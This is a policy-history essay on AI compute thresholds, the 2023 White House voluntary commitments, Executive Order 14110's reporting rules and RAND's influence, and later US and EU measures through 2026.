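
These figures exclude salaries and earlier experiments, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, with 16-bit numbers, still the publicly known industry standard in 2025, the same chips run at half the speed, which doubles the cost. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but that many had spent $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

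### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute in law. The main advantage of compute is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, because a run that costs tens of millions of dollars requires them to reserve chips in advance. The EU Act relies on the same fact. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals state that providers can tell beforehand that they will cross the threshold. Test scores and user numbers are arguably better guides to risk, but nobody has them until a model exists.

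Compute is also easy to calculate and hard to game. A company can tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark, but if it cuts the training compute while using the same methods, it gets a weaker model. Cloud providers can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its data. And because compute is expensive, universities and start-ups fall below a high threshold.

Outside verification is the least developed of these advantages. Erben and colleagues concluded that a regulator probably could not verify compute comprehensively without new legal powers or international agreements. Cloud companies might refuse to hand over customer data, and the EU Act does not clearly oblige them to. Shavit's chip logs would help with verification, but he described them as a design with unsolved technical problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features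 were also already in use.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that although small language models sometimes beat larger ones, the best models of each period had consistently been those with the most compute. If a new danger is likely to appear first in the largest models, a government can find it early by testing every model above the current maximum. This supports a threshold just above the compute of the largest existing models, as the American one was in 2023. It gives less support to a fixed threshold that the whole industry later passes.

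### What the count leaves out

Better methods steadily reduce the compute a given ability requires. Before any government set a threshold, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that a new design matched a three-year-old translation system with 61 times less training compute. For language models, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Biden signed his order would have taken about 10^25 by the spring of 2026.

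Anderljung and colleagues foresaw the problem and suggested a threshold that falls by formula as models improve on standard tests, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. But a falling threshold would apply to more and more developers, many of them small, especially as computing gets cheaper. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the threshold is for. It should rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to find the first model with some new capability, but it has to fall if the aim is to cover every model with that capability. Erben and colleagues asked EU officials to choose between these aims, and preferred the first themselves.

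In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, giving it some of the stronger model's abilities for a fraction of the compute. Should the stronger model's compute count as well? Erben and colleagues advised against counting the compute used to produce synthetic training data, because developers can reuse the data and an auditor can rarely tell which model made it. But a recital of the EU Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that do count. New York's law addresses distillation more directly by covering models distilled from those above its threshold.

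Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar work after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, though this work usually takes only about 1% of the main run's compute. They would exclude it when measuring a model against a threshold, because scaling laws describe the main run and other companies may modify the same model many times. The EU includes it, and a company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it as a systemic-risk model if the changes take more than a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Office knew of no modification that large.

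The most awkward omission from a training-compute threshold is the compute spent when a model is in use. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have built models that reason at length before answering, and these do better on hard problems with more computing time. The training total stays the same however long the model reasons. Erben and colleagues list this among the developments that have weakened the link between training compute and capability. They also list training in which a model generates and learns from its own attempts, which makes use and training hard to separate.

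Other critics dispute the link between capability and danger. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that a model's training data, its safety training and the setting where people use it also affect risk. Cohere develops large models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but Heim and Koessler largely agree. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it correlates imperfectly with loss, as loss does with capability and capability with risk.

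Heim and Koessler conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger scrutiny but should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. A developer whose model crossed it would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine the safeguards. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, could apply from the start if the developer could drop them when they proved unnecessary. EU law already treats online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its risks, but the number of users does not determine what it must do about them. They read the American order and the EU Act as both using compute mostly in this way.

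Their reply deals well with harmless models above the line, whose makers only have to file some reports and run some tests. It deals much less well with dangerous models below the line, because the filter doesn't flag them. The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, though officials must first notice the model in some other way. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose such a risk.

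*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies rather than singling out particular models. Such a rule could apply to everything a leading company builds, including models trained with little compute. California combines the two approaches by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that trained a dangerous model with little compute would probably escape both kinds of rule.

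### How the numbers have aged

No model had passed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, according to Henshall. Whether any did before President Trump revoked it in January 2025 is uncertain. Cohere wrote in November 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2025, still placed 10^26 above the most advanced models, but it drew on Heim and Koessler's 2024 paper and so may have been out of date. The hardware to reach the threshold existed by July 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis. At 40% of top speed, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. The reporting threshold may therefore have applied to few completed models, or none, in the fifteen months the order was in force.

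The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the executive order ended. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it as having "emerged as a standard" for extra scrutiny, and cites Anderljung and colleagues among the sources of the general approach. The leading models of 2026 have almost certainly passed the threshold, because the compute behind the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. It is hard to count exactly how many models have passed it, because most leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use. California's technology department must review the state's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

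More models have crossed the EU's lower threshold, though estimates vary widely. Erben and colleagues forecast the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with results ranging from 25 to 2,007 models. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 by May 2026. The same blog had given 12 a month earlier, so the figure is shaky, but it suggests that the total is near the bottom of the forecast range. The number with legal duties may be smaller. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the Act does not apply to Chinese models unavailable in Europe, and may not cover image generators or models released before August 2025.

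Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They thought the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also proposed a review every six months. An automatic rule, such as a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, would need less work, but a leading company could shift the threshold by choosing what to disclose. The group did not oppose compute thresholds, since Heim was one of its four members, and it admitted that it would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

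Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and the threshold was still 10^25 in May 2026. Clark's prediction about the number of companies has held up only in part, if the count of about 30 models is right. The stronger criticism comes from CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, which warned that a fixed number could quickly become a poor guide to risk as training methods change. Raising the threshold would reduce the EU's workload but leave more of the efficient and distilled models below it.

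The US government has meanwhile tried a threshold based on test scores instead of compute. An order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, defends measuring cyberattack capability because whether a software flaw exists and whether a model exploits it both have yes-or-no answers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the test a sturdier foundation than Biden's order. The test measures a danger directly, which a count of operations cannot do, but it covers only one kind of danger, and officials cannot run it until a model exists.

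## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, three months before the executive order, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would test, protect and report on their most powerful future models. No law required them to do so. In a 2024 Washington AI Network interview, *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan*, President Biden's adviser recalled that the White House called in company heads in May 2023 to discuss the need for commitments. Officials then worked on the commitments with the companies, which returned with the result eleven weeks after the May meeting.

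The companies that made the eight commitments also helped write them, and most of the commitments resemble something that companies were already doing.

| What the companies promised | Closest earlier source |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders red-team new models | OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, begun in August 2022 |
| Share information about risks with each other and with governments | Cybersecurity practice and, in part, principles from June 2022 |
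| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Companies' existing protection of trade secrets |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Software companies' bug bounties |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | An industry labelling standard, in development since 2021 |
| Publish each model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Model cards, proposed in 2018 |
| Research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | Themes of the AI Bill of Rights blueprint, October 2022 |
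| Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | No specific proposal found |

### Company practice and computer security

The red-teaming promise has the clearest origin. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons or cyberattacks, control physical systems, show bias, or copy themselves. Self-replication was an unusual thing to test for, but ARC had already tested GPT-4 for it. It was also on the list of dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues, some of whom worked at these companies, had published in May. Whichever was the source, the companies probably brought the idea into the commitments.

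Red-teaming is an old technique in computer security. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), an official told reporters the day before the May meeting that the administration was working to adapt it for language models. The official was describing an event planned for August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. At the event, thousands of people, some from community colleges, tried to make the leading chatbots misbehave. The July text instead called for testing by specialists and covered only future models. But four of the seven companies had publicly agreed to the DEF CON test in May, which probably made it easier to ask them for outside testing in July.

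Three more of the promises look like computer security applied to AI. Companies could meet the promise on outside reporting by adding AI systems to their existing bounty programmes. They also promised to guard unreleased weights as they guarded their most valuable trade secrets, with limits on staff access and a programme to detect insider threats. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, note that senior American security officials had warned of Chinese attempts to steal models, and that the government had already briefed the companies. The companies also had their own reasons to agree. In CNAS's annotated copy of the announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist pointed out that frontier models have huge commercial value.

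The companies promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Founding an industry body usually takes longer than that, so they had probably planned it during the talks.

The promises on marking AI-generated content and publishing reports drew on older proposals. Adobe, Microsoft and others had founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021 to develop a standard for recording where an image or video came from. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed model cards, which are short public reports on a model's performance and limits, in 2018. Buchanan called model cards a big idea from civil society, which is only partly right because most of the group worked at Google at the time.

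The evidence is weak for a more obvious source of the July commitments, the *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment*, which OpenAI and two smaller developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published in June 2022. It advised developers to evaluate models thoroughly, document known weaknesses, state which uses needed extra care, and share what they learned about misuse, all of which has some counterpart in the July text. But it contains nothing on outside testers, weapons, theft of weights or the marking of images, and the commitments omit its advice on enforcing usage rules and on the working conditions of people who review model outputs. The wording also differs throughout. OpenAI was the only one of the three that took part in the July commitments, and it could offer a better template in its own later work on GPT-4.

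### Why the AI Bill of Rights left so little mark

The administration already had a finished text of its own, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which its science office published in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. According to the blueprint, automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should also know when one is used on them, get an explanation of the result, and be able to turn to a human instead. A long technical companion describes how to put each principle into practice.

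The blueprint also had supporters in the White House, where an official called it "an important anchor and a roadmap" in the May briefing. That week the administration announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) that the DEF CON testers would explore how well models matched the blueprint's principles. Yet the companies' July text does not mention the blueprint, and it treats discrimination and privacy mainly as subjects for research. The blueprint would have given people protection against biased systems, whereas the companies promised to study bias and publish what they knew about it.

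One reason is that the blueprint was written for a different problem, the use of automated systems by employers, landlords and hospitals to make decisions about people. A company that trains a general-purpose model can't offer a rejected tenant a human reviewer, and the blueprint is little help to an official worried about stolen model weights.

Officials may also have seen less need for a new agreement on rights. Buchanan often said that whatever was illegal before AI was still illegal with it, and four enforcement agencies had announced in April 2023 that they would apply existing law to AI harms. No comparable law covered a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Bargaining is the third likely reason. A voluntary text contains only what its signatories will accept, and research on bias was much easier to accept than a right to opt out. No public record of the talks shows who asked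 for what, so this is an inference.

The AI Risk Management Framework did slightly better. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in January 2023 after circulating drafts the year before, so it counts as prepared in advance. It is a voluntary guide to handling AI risks, organised under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The July text cites it once, as an example of a standard that companies might develop or adopt through their forum. Companies could easily accept that, since each organisation using the framework decides how much risk to tolerate. But the dangers on the red-teaming list did not come from the framework.

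### What the text left open

Commitments about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Anthropic had released Claude 2 only ten days earlier, so the clause was probably still being edited in July. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter had used GPT-4 as a yardstick in March, but the clause looks improvised, because no earlier proposal has been found for this list of products or for "overall more powerful" as a test.

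As Fist noted, a new model only as good as GPT-4 fell outside the commitments, however dangerous GPT-4 might prove to be. Nobody explained how to compare two models overall, or whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of a future release. If it meant the day of release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to red-team its models.

The companies also let each developer decide whether to release its model weights. In the announcement, they agreed that weights should be released only when intended and when security risks had been considered. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole". Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model that same week, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. All seven companies had to agree to the text, and Ee and O'Brien found the omission unsurprising because Meta favoured open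 release and most of the others were wary of it.

There was no such open split over what a bad test result should lead to, and Shevlane and colleagues had already proposed an answer in May, but the July text did not include one. Ee and O'Brien noted that it did not even require senior managers to see the results before deciding on a release, or outside experts to test the final version rather than an earlier one. Anthropic published a rule for responding to bad results two months later, so at least one signatory was willing to go further than the group.

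The commitments contain no means of enforcement. In Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), White House chief of staff Jeff Zients told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had, but that legislation was also needed. Fist wanted a way for companies to prove they had kept their promises, particularly on security, where measures adopted on paper may not work in practice.

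### More signatories and the G7 code

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), partly fixed the scope problem by comparing each new model with its own developer's previous best, so the commitments could cover a Cohere model weaker than GPT-4. But it also added qualifications. Companies had to test for a given danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only as far as their contracts allowed.

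The administration consulted 20 countries while developing the commitments and announced in July that it would seek an international code of conduct. On 30 October the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published one under the Hiroshima process, a programme that Japan had begun. All eight American commitments have counterparts among the code's 11. The other three cover risk-management policies, technical standards, and the protection of data and intellectual property. The phrase "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" appears word for word in both documents. The announced intention and the matching text make this one of the best-documented borrowings of 2023. The code is also voluntary, but companies did not sign it individually as they had signed the White House commitments.

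### Did the companies keep their promises?

The most thorough check is Wang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and scored all 16 signatories on public evidence about each company's main model at the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

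The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspected that the first seven had been closer to compliance from the start. That fits the fact that the commitments grew out of those companies' own practice.

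Companies scored highest on marking audio and images, at 92%, but many earned full marks because they made no models that generate them. The eight that did averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this as 17% in one place and 23% in another because Palantir has full marks in the detailed table and apparently none in the lower figure. No company met the item on helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

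These scores measure disclosure, so they can't show how well any company protected its model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret. They also had to decide for themselves what would satisfy a promise such as "protecting children". The scores can't show what the commitments changed either, because there are no matching scores from before July 2023. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for instance, but they may have done so anyway because it is good advertising.

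Buchanan said in 2024 that companies were publishing lengthy reports on their testing. That was true of the three he mentioned, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only five of the 16 companies got credit for reporting safety evaluations.

### Self-regulation or a bridge

Critics expected little of the commitments from the start. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory, told NPR that people with a profit motive should join the conversation but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, thought established firms could shape such rules to suit themselves and leave newcomers without a say. In Tech Brew (2023), the linguist Emily Bender suggested that the White House wanted to look active because Congress was divided. She and Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher, put more hope in the Federal Trade Commission, which already had legal powers and had just opened an investigation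 into OpenAI.

The White House's September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, accepted in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* that the market limits how far a company can go by itself. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Some of the people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* defended them as a fast and flexible prototype that policymakers could learn from.

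The October 2023 executive order made part of the commitments mandatory by using emergency powers to require developers to hand over safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress never passed a replacement. Three states now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but those laws draw at least as much on companies' scaling policies as on the White House commitments.

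The critics were right about who wrote the commitments, and the gaps in the text are mostly where a rule would have burdened at least one signatory. It is harder to argue that the commitments prevented stricter rules, because the executive order followed within about a hundred days and the deadlock in Congress that Bender described was older than the agreement.

In September 2026 the federal government again turned to voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the agreement provides for independent audits, stronger internal controls and a board-level committee to review progress. The 2023 text did not provide for auditors, so the new text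 is stronger in that respect. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the agreement as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. As in 2023, the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was a start, much as Zients had in 2023.

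The public can check even less of the government's other voluntary scheme, under which companies submit new models for security review before release. Officials finished its framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News reported on it the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim objected that outsiders could not judge the tests or who had shaped them. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 promises because the White House had published them.

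## Executive Order 14110 and its reporting rules

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, a long order covering safety, workers, civil rights and privacy. Much of it instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also placed legal duties on private companies. Of all the 2023 measures, that section offers the best evidence of who brought a proposal into government.

### What companies had to report

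The section covered any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to be good at them. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

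These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance that NIST, the federal standards agency, would write. Until that guidance arrived, they had to report only tests they had already run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

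The duties applied to models above interim compute thresholds of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. A computing cluster was covered if it was in a single data centre, had fast links between its machines, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That takes about 100,000 H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers, the size of xAI's 2024 cluster in Memphis, or about 50,000 working with 8-bit numbers.

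Section 4.2 did not let the government stop a training run or block a release. The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also surveys American industry. The bureau treats survey answers as confidential, so officials would have learned what the companies were building without the public finding out.

### A Korean War law applied to AI

The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to mobilise industry for the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, as Trump and Biden both did during the pandemic. Its lesser-known Section 705 lets the president demand information from businesses.

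Biden used the Defense Production Act because Congress had not passed an AI law and he wanted reporting to be mandatory. Ben Buchanan, his AI adviser, told the Washington AI Network in 2024 that the government had no power to make companies publish their training data or label AI-generated content. He said the administration was fully using its existing powers and would eventually need Congress to act.

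The idea of using this law for AI predated ChatGPT. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) wrote that section 705 could collect information about AI research and help officials forecast breakthroughs. Baker, a former chief judge of the American military's highest appeals court, wrote the paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He considered the power strong and clearly written but expected controversy if officials used it outside the traditional defence industry. President George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 that in peacetime the power could "intrude inappropriately" on people who owned and worked in businesses. Baker did not work out which AI developers should report, or when.

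The controversy he predicted followed. *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, asked whether a president could compel these disclosures, since an executive order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already holds. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objected that stretching the Act would endanger its use in real emergencies.

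Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued in detail that the reporting rules were unlawful. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Presidents had used the Act to secure supplies such as minerals, energy and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation. She added that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance.

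Part of this argument is mistaken. Mehra traces the rules to vague worries about ethics and bias, but she quotes the order's opening statements of purpose, while the reporting rules in section 4.2 concern weapons, cyberattacks and stolen models. The Act's definition of national defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure, which covers computer systems. Her point about regulation is harder to answer. A survey of what the AI industry can produce would be close to ordinary practice, and the bureau had conducted one in 1994, but a standing duty to hand over safety test results looks more like product oversight. Even so, Mehra thought courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which implies that an order with a different justification might have survived.

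No court settled the matter before the order ended. In February 2026 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that Hegseth was probably relying on the Act's power to compel contracts, which is far more coercive than a demand for information. Republicans had called even Biden's use of the Act overreach, but Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not apply to AI at all.

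### RAND's drafts

RAND is a non-profit research organisation that has advised the US government on national security for 75 years. In September 2024 Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to ask what part RAND had played in the order. According to his letter, Politico had reported in December 2023 that a senior RAND information scientist and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

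RAND described a smaller role. Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND had supplied expertise at policymakers' request. RAND helped by all of these accounts, though they differ on how much it wrote. By then RAND had reason to play down its part, which makes its admission more believable.

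Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Readers can check this claim against his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in sections 4.1 to 4.4 of the order | What changed |
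|---|---|---|
| Require reports on clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, make them secure, and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report large clusters, and cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs | Much higher size threshold, no security standard for clusters, and checks only on foreign customers |
| Require developers of models above about 10^26 operations to protect them from theft | Developers above the same threshold report how they protect their models | Companies describe their security but need not meet a standard |
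| Have independent assessors examine frontier models before and during training and before release, and hold back unsafe ones | Developers report their own red-team results | No independent assessment and no power to hold back a model |
| Create a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None | Missing |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to check their customers | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it | A funding condition replaces a general legal duty |
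| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers the screening of sequences | A funding condition again, with no length specified |

Cruz was therefore right about the subject of five recommendations, but the order weakened all five. His letter is unreliable in other ways. He treats the order as a plan to control speech, and he calls Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, the charitable arm of AI companies. The foundation's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

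The timing further weakens the comparison. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials had probably written much of it. He may have been repeating advice he had already given them, or their plans may have influenced his advice.

Matheny's own testimony is better evidence because it shows the proposal taking shape months earlier. On 8 March 2023, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he suggested only that officials consider tracking advanced computing hardware and what people used it for. By 19 April, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he was recommending that the government use the Defense Production Act to require companies to report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Six months later, the order used the same law to impose these reporting requirements, which are the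 core of section 4.2. His 22 June testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, shortly before *Frontier AI Regulation* published the same figure.

RAND's role in bringing ideas into the order is better documented than any other group's role in a 2023 measure. RAND's proposals and the order share an unusual choice of law and the same things to report, and RAND has admitted a role in the drafting. It is less clear that RAND originated the ideas. Matheny was CSET's founding director and worked in the White House until June 2022, and Alstott had also worked in the White House. They may have brought back ideas they first discussed as officials. A dated RAND draft would help to settle how much of the final wording was RAND's.

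### What officials added

Parts of the order built on existing government programmes. Arnold & Porter (2023) trace the checks on cloud customers to Trump's order of 19 January 2021, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign customers' identities. Biden's order extended the planned checks to customers of foreign resellers and added reports on AI training. For this it relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On gene synthesis, it told officials to draw on existing government guidance. RAND's advice on both subjects therefore reinforced work already under way.

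The interim list of red-team tests closely follows the commitments companies made at the White House in July. None of the four RAND testimonies includes the definition of a dual-use foundation model, the lower threshold for biological models or the measurement of computing clusters by speed, so officials probably added these, perhaps with RAND's help.

Officials may also have left out some proposals because the president lacked the power to impose them. Section 705 of the Act lets the government ask a company how it protects its models, but not set a security standard or hold back a release. The president can attach conditions to federal research grants, and the order used that power for gene synthesis. Most of Alstott's stronger proposals would have needed a new law. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the changes better than a general wish to soften the rules, since the order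 made reporting compulsory where the law allowed.

The choice of which law to use was an idea prepared in advance, though only in outline. The reporting scheme was written after ChatGPT's release, and the checks on cloud customers and genetic material extended existing measures.

### The money behind the experts

Cruz objected to both the advice and the people giving it. According to his letter, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks. Open Philanthropy also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, and Matheny sat on the institute's board. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Cruz argued that the resulting order protected established AI companies.

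The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) extended the criticism to Buchanan. Matheny had recruited him to the White House from CSET, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic. The 2021 paper on using the Defense Production Act for AI also came from CSET, so the legal idea, the adviser and the drafters were all connected to the same network.

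Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He pointed out that Trump and Biden had both used the same law to bring in AI experts. RAND can make a similar defence. It runs four federally funded research centres, and governments routinely ask such bodies for technical drafts because few officials can define a training run well enough for a legal text.

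The claim that the order served the funders' financial interests is weak. Its reporting duties fell on the largest developers, including Anthropic, while smaller competitors were far below the thresholds. The network's influence over priorities is a more serious concern. People with a common funder supplied detailed proposals on biological weapons, cyberattacks and stolen models, and officials short of time had an obvious reason to use them. As the Examiner acknowledges, donors often support people who already agree with them, but their money still gives those views more weight in policy. Even so, the network's influence was strongest in one part of the order. Other parts drew on the administration's AI Bill of Rights and set out aims on discrimination and workers' rights, which the network had not prioritized.

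### An unfinished rule

The government took more than ten months after the order to propose turning section 4.2 into a permanent rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in September 2024, would have added the duties to the bureau's regulations on industrial surveys. Companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

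The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had avoided the deadlock in Congress by using an executive order, which a new president could revoke alone. A RAND paper quoted in Cruz's letter had warned of this in April 2024 and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation.

### Trump's order of June 2026

Trump's advisers had criticised Biden's approach as burdensome, but Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 they were close to adopting many of his policies. The main reason was Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find software flaws alarmed national security officials. Encode, an AI policy group, cites press reports that the White House was considering requiring government testing and approval of models before release. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, compared the process to approving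 a new drug.

Trump called off a planned signing on 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). On 2 June he signed *Executive Order 14409* (White House, 2026), which made the scheme voluntary and stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the order as his administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

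Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using the classified cyber test. The developer can then give agencies access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Biden's order required companies to send in documents, whereas Trump's invites them to let officials use the model. This could reveal more about a model than documents do, but it happens only if the developer agrees. The new scheme also doesn't cover biological weapons or self-replication, which Biden's order did.

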